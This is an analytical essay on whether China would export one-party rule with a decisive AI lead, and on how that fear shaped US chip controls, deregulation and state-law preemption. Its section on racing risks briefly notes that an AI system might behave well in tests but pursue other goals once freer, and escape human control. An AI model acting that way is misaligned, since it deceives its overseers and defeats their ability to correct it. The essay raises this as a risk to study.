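Since the theories agree about Taiwan, a better test is how China treats a weak democracy that it doesn't claim. Mongolia has about 3.5 million people, lies between China and Russia, and sells most of its exports to China. It has held competitive elections since 1990, and Beijing has tolerated them. But when the Dalai Lama, Tibet's exiled spiritual leader, visited in 2016, China suspended talks on a loan that Mongolia badly needed and charged new fees on goods crossing the border. Within weeks, Mongolia's foreign minister said the government would not let the Dalai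 Lama visit again.

China used its power over Mongolia to isolate a man it considers a separatist, and left the elections alone, which is almost exactly what the regime-security theory predicts. Mongolia is an imperfect test, because Russia would object if China tried to take it over, and a decisive lead in AI would remove that obstacle. Still, if China wanted its neighbours to adopt one-party rule, it could have put far more pressure on Mongolia than it has.

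New Chinese territorial claims, especially after a success in Taiwan, would support the theory that aims grow with power. Loans or security deals that required a government to cancel elections or ban opposition parties would also support it. If China instead kept working with opposition parties after they defeated China-friendly governments in elections, that would be evidence against wide ambitions, and stronger evidence the more powerful China became.

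A decisive lead would also give China a new motive to stop other countries from building equally powerful AI, since the lead would last only until one of them caught up. Beijing might inspect their data centres, control their supply of chips or sabotage their laboratories. These countries could keep their elections, but they would lose control over their most important technology and much of their ability to defend themselves. An American government with the same lead would also be tempted to do this.

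## How has the claim shaped American AI policy?

Nobody knows what China would do with a decisive lead in AI, but American officials have spent almost a decade making policy on the assumption that it must not get one. They have worried about China's military power, about its companies' share of the market, and about its values, meaning the censorship and one-party rule that might spread with its technology. Only the worry about values is the export claim. It comes up often in speeches and lobbying, but much less often among the official reasons for what the government did:

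| Date | Step | Main reasons officials gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI reports | Military power and technological strength, with some concern about values |
| October 2022 | Biden limits chip sales to China | Military power, then human rights abuses in China |
| January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's AI order | Freeing American companies, "dominance" |
| July 2025 | *America's AI Action Plan* | Market share |
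| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of H200 chips to China | American jobs and revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | Security, the economy, "dominance" |
| November 2026 | New limits on remote use of American chips | National security |

### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began in July 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon said in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the contest mattered at least as much as the space race. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI had lobbied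 for an increase, and both won large contracts in this period.

These were mostly arguments about military power, but the export claim also appeared in official policy. Trump's first National Security Strategy, in December 2017, accused China of spreading "features of its authoritarian system", including corruption and surveillance.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His argument was about market share, and it fits badly with the claim that China wants to export its system of government, because facial recognition is one of the main technologies that critics accuse China of supplying to autocrats.

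In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that America was not prepared. It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It also warned that China was using AI for repression at home and increasingly abroad. The warning about repression abroad concerns China's supply of technology, and the studies of Huawei's customers give it some support.

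On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration blocked sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department said it acted because China used such technology for advanced weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. It mainly meant abuses of China's own people, so even its argument about values concerned entrenchment at home. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that in some technologies America must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

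Some of the people behind the controls had thought about AI for years, including Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford before he went to the White House. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, more officials came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first might dominate permanently. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that all their background conversations with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

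Transformer has a conflict of interest in describing these influences, which it discloses. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research groups that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's policy. To its credit, Transformer includes its funder among the influences it lists.

Under Biden, fear of a Chinese lead prompted chip controls, but the government also imposed new rules on American companies. In October 2023, Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

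### The repeal of Biden's order and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day DeepSeek released R1, so the release can't have caused the repeal. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Competition with China may also have motivated them, but they were going to revoke the order whatever DeepSeek did.

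The *Action Plan* of July 2025 put less weight on keeping technology from China and more on getting other countries to buy American technology. Officials' views of AGI help explain this. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If no country will soon gain a decisive lead, there is less reason to deny China chips, and market share matters more.

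At least two of the plan's few references to China concern values. One is an instruction to test Chinese models for Party talking points, and another is an accusation that Chinese companies are trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. These worries are reasonable, but they have little to do with most of the plan's domestic measures, such as removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction and buying more AI for the Pentagon.

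The plan had an effect in China too. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when it came out. A Chinese participant complained that its opening words about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but American lobbyists make the same argument in reverse when they say that America can't risk having rules because China is racing.

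### Using China against regulation

A clear early test of the argument came in 2024, when Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby against SB 1047, the state's bill on safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but he gave a different reason. He objected that it applied to the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The China argument may have contributed to the opposition he was responding to, which included OpenAI and several prominent Democrats in Congress. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The race with China was no less intense by then,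 so he evidently didn't think it ruled out regulation.

OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 shows how flexible the argument can be. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one attached to every policy proposal. OpenAI contrasted American AI "built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", then used the contrast to support a list of requests:

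- faster construction of data centres
- more use of AI by the government
- looser copyright limits on the data that companies use to train models
- protection from state AI laws

OpenAI's request about data centres follows fairly naturally, since more computing power helps a country stay ahead. Government purchases would certainly help OpenAI, but it is less obvious how they would stop China from spreading autocracy. On copyright, OpenAI argued that Chinese developers will train on whatever they like, so American developers will lose if they can't. That is a fair point about competition, but paying authors would mostly add expense rather than slow developers down, and OpenAI would need to show that the expense is large enough to change who wins. A reader could also agree with OpenAI about the Communist Party and still think that authors should be paid.

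The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. Its head warned that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two other super PACs, one for California.

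All of these groups wanted fewer rules, and they mostly talked about who would lead, not about how China governs.

### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for recurring ideas in about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One recurring idea, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies promote the country's values by building AI. Leach argues that this idea made the companies harder to criticise, because regulation could look un-American.

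One of Leach's examples is Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, who said that Beijing insists that Chinese AI should reinforce the Party's values, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens open societies. China's 2023 rules do require AI to reinforce the Party's values. Leach reads Coons's remarks as a warning about the spread of the "Chinese system", but in the quoted passage Coons speaks only of AI "being developed in China".

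Rijul Gupta, who heads a deepfake-detection company, urged senators not to copy China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the senators should balance national security against "preserving the U.S. lead". Nvidia sells chips abroad, and Dally was treating the lead as a reason for lighter security restrictions.

Gupta warned that America might regulate as heavily as China does, while Zuckerberg and David Sacks warned that it might regulate more heavily. Both warnings can be right if they are about different rules, since China controls political speech by chatbots far more tightly than America does. But then neither is much use as a general argument against regulation. Someone deciding whether companies should safety-test a model needs to know China's rules on safety testing, not its rules on political speech.

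Leach gives good evidence that these arguments existed but weaker evidence of how much they mattered. The study quotes representative examples but doesn't count how often each idea came up. Leach also writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the study's list puts only 8 of the 21 witnesses purely in that category. Including former employees and researchers with ties to companies brings the number to 13. The others include law and journalism professors, media executives and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

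The senators in charge still supported regulation. In September 2023 the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring licences for developers of powerful models and limiting exports of advanced AI to China. The proposal never became law, but it shows that two senators could take the rivalry with China seriously and still want stricter rules than the industry did.

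### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so the states have written most of the rules. The industry's main political goal since 2025 has been pre-emption, a federal measure that would override those state rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters said that America couldn't beat China with fifty sets of rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after objections from governors, child-safety groups and musicians. The vote is a large exception to what Samm Sacks has called an open secret in Washington, that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

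Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they tried to use the annual defence bill, but members of both parties blocked them (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order telling the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws would also lose some federal broadband money. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justifies the order by power and wealth rather than values. It begins with national and economic security and "dominance across many domains", and also describes a race with adversaries for supremacy.

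An order can't repeal a state law, and Trump has had only partial success since. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows the sequence:

- On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules override state laws such as Colorado's when they conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.
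- Colorado had already rewritten its AI law in May, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

Colorado is the best evidence that federal pressure worked, but the lawsuits weren't the only cause. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, long before Trump's order, and the state had already delayed the law. Elsewhere the order seems to have deterred few legislators. Six months after Trump signed it, states were increasingly regulating AI despite it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

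Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have overridden state laws for three years. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. That would defeat the industry's purpose, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so Trahan's version has better prospects than a plain ban.

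By December 2026, opponents of regulation had failed to get a federal ban on state laws, and supporters had failed to get a federal safety law. The China argument doesn't necessarily explain the second failure. Congress hasn't passed a general privacy law either, after more than twenty years of trying, and for much of that time hardly anyone said that such a law would let China dominate the world. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one about electricity bills.

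### Selling chips to China

On 8 December 2025, three days before he signed the order against state laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The American government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was much better than anything Nvidia had been allowed to sell there since the controls tightened, though it is not Nvidia's best chip.

China's AI companies lack computing power more than anything else, so someone who believed that Chinese AI threatened freedom everywhere should have found the chip sales far more alarming than a Colorado law about discrimination by hiring software. If the claim that China wants to export its political system were driving policy, the US government would have restricted the chips before turning to the Colorado law.

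David Sacks replies that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. On this view, each sale takes a customer from Huawei and keeps China dependent on a supplier that Washington controls. Someone who sincerely believes that China wants to export its system could accept this argument, so the chip sales don't prove that anyone is lying.

But America can't take back a chip it has sold, and China will be dependent only if it chooses to buy, which so far it mostly hasn't. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, the sales have helped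 China less than critics feared and haven't created the dependence Sacks wanted.

The administration has since tightened other controls. Chinese companies can avoid the limits on buying chips by renting them in foreign data centres. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. American companies operating in those countries are largely exempt.

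The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives national security as the reason for the rule and repeats the goal of getting the world to adopt American technology. The five countries, which include the democracies Brazil and Indonesia, are on the list because of smuggling, not because of how they govern themselves.

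Many members of Congress want to go further. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a House-passed bill on remote access and Senate proposals to let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China. Such reviews would limit the president's freedom to make another deal like the one over the H200.

### Does money explain the argument?

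Most of the people who make the China argument stand to gain from it. Palantir and Scale AI have Pentagon contracts. The fund Aschenbrenner started after publishing his essays now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in companies that supply energy, chips and data centres for AI. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't make them wrong.

American companies also have conflicting financial interests. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and wants to cut off their supply of chips. Judging these arguments by who profits would discredit both, though at least one must be partly right.

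Acting on the argument at a financial loss is better evidence of sincerity than writing an essay about it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese ones, wherever they are based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese rivals to learn from its models. Anthropic shares the fear of China but also endorsed SB 53, California's AI regulation bill, so that fear alone can't explain why others ask for less regulation.

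The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted America to stay ahead of China, but they chose different policies. Biden's added reporting rules and chip controls, while Trump's removed the reporting rules and loosened some of the controls. They differed mostly because they held different beliefs about regulation in general and about how close AGI is. In his second week back in office, Trump ordered agencies across the government to remove ten existing rules for every new one. An administration with that policy would probably have cut AI rules even if China had no AI industry.

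The argument may still have had a small effect on the outcome. It gives Democrats a reason to oppose regulation that doesn't sound like a favour to business, and it is probably one reason Pentagon money arrived so easily. To measure its effect, researchers would need evidence such as the votes or private notes of undecided legislators, which none of the work on this subject has.

### The talks with Xi in 2026

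In spring 2026, around the time Bessent posted about who should set the global standard for AI, the Wall Street Journal reported that he might lead official talks on AI with China. Trump and Xi have met three times since.

The first meeting, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, produced little. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reported few major new deals. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

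In September Xi came to Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November, and to set up a channel for dealing with serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, which doesn't distinguish today's chatbots from actual superintelligence.

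At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would not cover a drone that picks its own target in a small clash. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers more, but neither agreement has a published way to check compliance.

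*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Xi also called in Shenzhen for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation. This makes it harder to argue that America must race because China will never discuss limits, though it doesn't show that Xi cares more about safety than Trump does. The side that is behind has more to gain from rules that slow everyone down, and Xi also wants an end to the chip controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those controls among the disputes that the meeting left open.

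American officials can believe the export claim and still talk to China, just as Ronald Reagan negotiated with a Soviet Union that he called an evil empire. The agenda is more revealing, because the outcomes that the two governments announced cover accidents, weapons and trade, but not surveillance exports, censorship in Chinese models or the training of foreign officials. When Bessent explained in November why American companies must stay ahead, he cited "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers, which is a reasonable argument about security but doesn't concern the export of China's system of government.

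### A bill to stop the race

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that rejects the race. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems that show certain warning signs of it, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

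Conservatives had already accused Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials that spring, after he appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation. The head of the American Edge Project said that China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". Such a campaign, if it exists, has no bearing on whether superintelligence is safe to build.

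Opponents have a better objection, that China might continue if America stopped. Sanders's answer is to seek an agreement with Beijing. That would require each country to check what the other is building, but so far they have agreed on little more than a way to call each other when something goes wrong.

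## If the claim were true, would a fast, lightly regulated race follow?

Even if Beijing would use a decisive lead in AI to impose one-party rule on other countries, a fast, lightly regulated race would make sense only if China might otherwise get that lead, light regulation would help prevent it, and the race didn't do more harm than it avoided. The first condition depends partly on whether China would carry on if America stopped, which depends partly on what China is trying to build.

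### Is China racing for a decisive lead?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he argues that China's government isn't behaving as if it believed this.

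In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably wouldn't reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argued that American companies were racing to AGI against each other rather than against China.

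Beijing's plans mostly fit this account. The AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy for AI, aims to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and gives computing power its own chapter. But its only statement on AGI, Transformer reports, is that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a broadly useful technology, like electricity, more than a weapon.

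A state-led rush to build superintelligence would require China to gather its scarce chips in a few places, and Transformer found no concerted effort to do this. However, *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a national network that pools computing power from underused data centres, and new central control over where companies build data centres. Beijing wants both measures to reduce waste, but they could also make it easier to concentrate computing power later.

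China's AI companies are more ambitious than its government. The heads of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie called AI that improves itself a critical path to AGI in November 2026. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one, so Zhipu's interest in it is the best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. It is less clear that the companies expect superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that they take AGI seriously, but not yet what might come after it.

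Their models are also good. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so they probably favour its model. In April the American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts the gap at four months, and most experts Axios consulted say about half a year.

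Some people in China do see AI as a race the country must win. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports an academic's warning that China must not lose, partly because defeat could weaken its position towards Taiwan. Others worry more about the technology. The Party already fears what chatbots might say, so it has good reason to fear a superintelligence. In mid-November its policy magazine, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival, though it didn't call for slowing down. China's spy chief has warned that foreigners could use AI against its political system.

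Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the government but less so about the companies. The sources that support him also overlap, since Transformer's article draws on a paper he co-wrote and the triple-risk paper relies on his work. An advocate of racing can reply that the Party could take over any Chinese company's model once it saw the value, which could give Beijing a decisive lead it never planned. That is possible, but a company with limited chips and no national programme behind it is less likely to gain such a lead.

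### Does light regulation buy a lead?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes the national security argument for deregulation on its own terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight could remove. Abiri thinks this belief rests on three assumptions, and rejects all of them:

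- A country that moves faster will stay ahead.
- Safety rules seriously slow innovation.
- Moving ahead without those rules makes the country safer.

Against the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is a weak measure, because gaps in test scores shrink whenever both sides approach full marks, and their size depends on the tests used. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) put the gap at about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although Abiri's earlier figure was lower. The estimates of the lead in months are more useful, and they also suggest that it is short.

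A short lead can support either side. Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that will vanish within months. But slow regulation could erase a six-month lead, so the length of the delay matters a lot.

Good measurements of that delay are scarce. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, as long as some estimates of America's entire lead today. No law required this, though, and some of the work also made the model more useful. Rules have sometimes held back other industries. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store.

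Abiri relies mainly on environmental rules, which research has generally found to have small effects on competitiveness, and credits them with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. This comparison overstates the benefits of AI regulation, because emission limits helped create customers for electric cars and a safety test for chatbots is unlikely to do the same. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, but the United States has no general AI law and attracts far more AI investment than the European Union.

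Even so, a delay may reduce the American lead by less than companies suggest. Suppose a law adds one month of testing before each release. Every American model then comes out a month later, so a six-month lead shrinks to five months and stays there, unless the testing also delays training of the next model. A rule about releases also leaves companies free to use unreleased models for their own research, so it would hardly slow a race to superintelligence. For the same reason, it would do little to make that race safer.

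Copying American models may shorten America's lead more than regulation does. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say this isn't the only reason the companies are catching up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists other ways Chinese AI draws on America's, including smuggled chips and espionage, and argues that people should ask how big the gap would be if America slowed down.

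As a rough illustration, suppose China is six months behind and America pauses for a year. If Chinese companies make all of their own progress, they end the year six months ahead. If half of their progress comes from copying American advances, and the pause stops that half, they only catch up. Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying, but the larger the share, the more America would gain from better security rather than speed.

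Abiri's third objection is that deregulation would make America less safe even if it sped up AI development. The dangers include cyberattacks in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. A company that skips safety checks to beat China may release a model that helps China's hackers as much as America's.

### Does racing add dangers?

The triple-risk paper, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that America might lose the race, end up in a war, or lose control of its own AI.

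A race could lead to war because governments may hand more military decisions to machines to save time. The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear response with its "dead hand" system. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. And a government might attack first if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. According to the paper, though, leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make such an attack less likely, and neither country would lightly bomb a nuclear power's data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a strategic disadvantage.

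Loss of control has no real parallel in earlier arms races. Developers reward an AI system for its behavior in training, but they can't reliably tell why it behaves that way. A system may therefore behave well in tests but pursue other goals once it has more freedom. Developers in a hurry have less time to discover this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have warned that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind.

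Aschenbrenner replies that America could use part of its lead to work on safety. The triple-risk paper raises several doubts about this. China would have to refrain from attacking while America pulled ahead, and then accept America's terms. The American government would have to care about safety when the time came, and the paper finds little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator in America.

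A more practical problem is that each leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company. A lead over China gives these companies time for safety only if they also stop racing each other, and the government would probably have to make them. So the best safety argument for a lead also supports regulating the companies that have it. tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together even if China won't sign a deal.

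Much of this disagreement comes down to whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines, which have different implications for a race:

| Doctrine | What it expects | What racing could achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | Whoever builds superintelligence first controls it and can overpower everyone else | It could decide which country dominates |
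| Extinction | Nobody can control superintelligence | It brings disaster sooner, whichever country wins |
| Replacement | AI takes over many jobs but gives nobody a decisive lead | Economic growth and ordinary military advantages |

Only the dominance doctrine fits the case for racing to stop China from imposing its system. Someone unsure which doctrine is right can still favour racing, but they then need to weigh the chance that racing stops a Chinese dictatorship against the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

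### A break-even calculation

A simple formula makes that comparison easier. On this ground alone, racing pays only if:

p × q × H > r × C

- p is the chance that a China with a decisive lead would impose its system on other countries.
- q is how much racing reduces China's chance of getting that lead.
- H is the harm if China imposes its system.
- r is how much racing adds to the chance of a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or AI escaping human control.
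- C is the harm of that catastrophe.

Suppose p is 10 percent, racing cuts China's chance of leading by 20 percentage points, and Chinese rule would be as bad as the catastrophe. Racing then pays only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). With q still at 20 points, other assumptions give these limits for r:

| Chance that a leading China imposes its system (p) | H equal to C | H half of C | H a tenth of C |
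| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points | 1 point |

These limits are fairly tight. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. If racing raised that chance to 7 percent, the added risk would cancel the whole benefit in the main example. But someone who puts p at 50 percent and thinks worldwide one-party rule would be as bad as extinction could accept a rise from 5 to almost 15 percent. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be twice as bad as extinction could accept twice as much added risk.

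The value of q is easy to overstate. If China has only a 10 percent chance of getting a decisive lead without an American race, racing can't reduce that chance by more than 10 points, so it matters whether China is really racing. Racing should also be compared with the next best policy rather than with doing nothing. If chip controls alone would achieve 15 of the 20 points in the main example, racing adds only 5, and the limit on r falls from 2 points to half a point.

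H also depends on how widely China would impose its system, and it might do so in only one place. Taiwan would probably lose its democracy if China had a decisive lead, so suppose p is 90 percent for Taiwan. Taiwan has about 0.3 percent of the world's people. If H is the same share of C, racing to save Taiwan is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Taiwan's freedom still matters, but a worldwide catastrophe would harm the people of Taiwan too.

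The calculation leaves out other benefits of an American lead, such as economic growth. It also can't determine r, and people who disagree about r will disagree about racing even if they accept every other number.

### What happened in the Intelligence Rising games

People who have spent years simulating this choice have become less afraid of a Chinese win. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies. The games ran between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours of play.

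In the games, the side losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Theft of models or the methods behind them was among the most common events. In many games, several teams reached very powerful AI at about the same time, so nobody won outright.

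The facilitators came away more worried about a war over AI and "more accepting of the notion of China 'winning'", especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They don't say that a Chinese win would be good, but they came to think that such an agreement could make H much smaller than C in the formula.

The games are weak evidence about the size of the danger. The designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and their rules partly determine how dangerous AI is in the game. Players also know that nobody will die if they start a war. The games are better evidence of how people behave under competition, and the theft and deception in them are at least plausible.

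### Other responses to the same fear

Chip controls would slow China down without requiring America to speed up. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, several analysts argued for tighter controls instead of faster American development, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). America could combine the controls with safety rules at home and use some of the extra time for testing.

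Chip controls also have drawbacks. Shortages have pushed Chinese companies to get more out of the chips they have, for instance with designs that run only part of a model for each question. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a "cornered China" may look for ways to pressure America, possibly around Taiwan. The controls therefore add some risk of war, though they don't force American companies to cut corners.

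Aid to democracies would address the kinds of Chinese influence for which there is better evidence. Costa Rica's prosecutors stopped the president from misusing citizens' data, which suggests that funding independent courts and journalists could protect a country that buys Chinese equipment. Cheap AI models without political censorship would give schools and businesses an alternative to Chinese ones. Arming Taiwan would help defend the democracy in most danger, though it might provoke Beijing. None of these measures would stop a country with a decisive lead in AI, but most would barely increase the danger of losing control of the technology.

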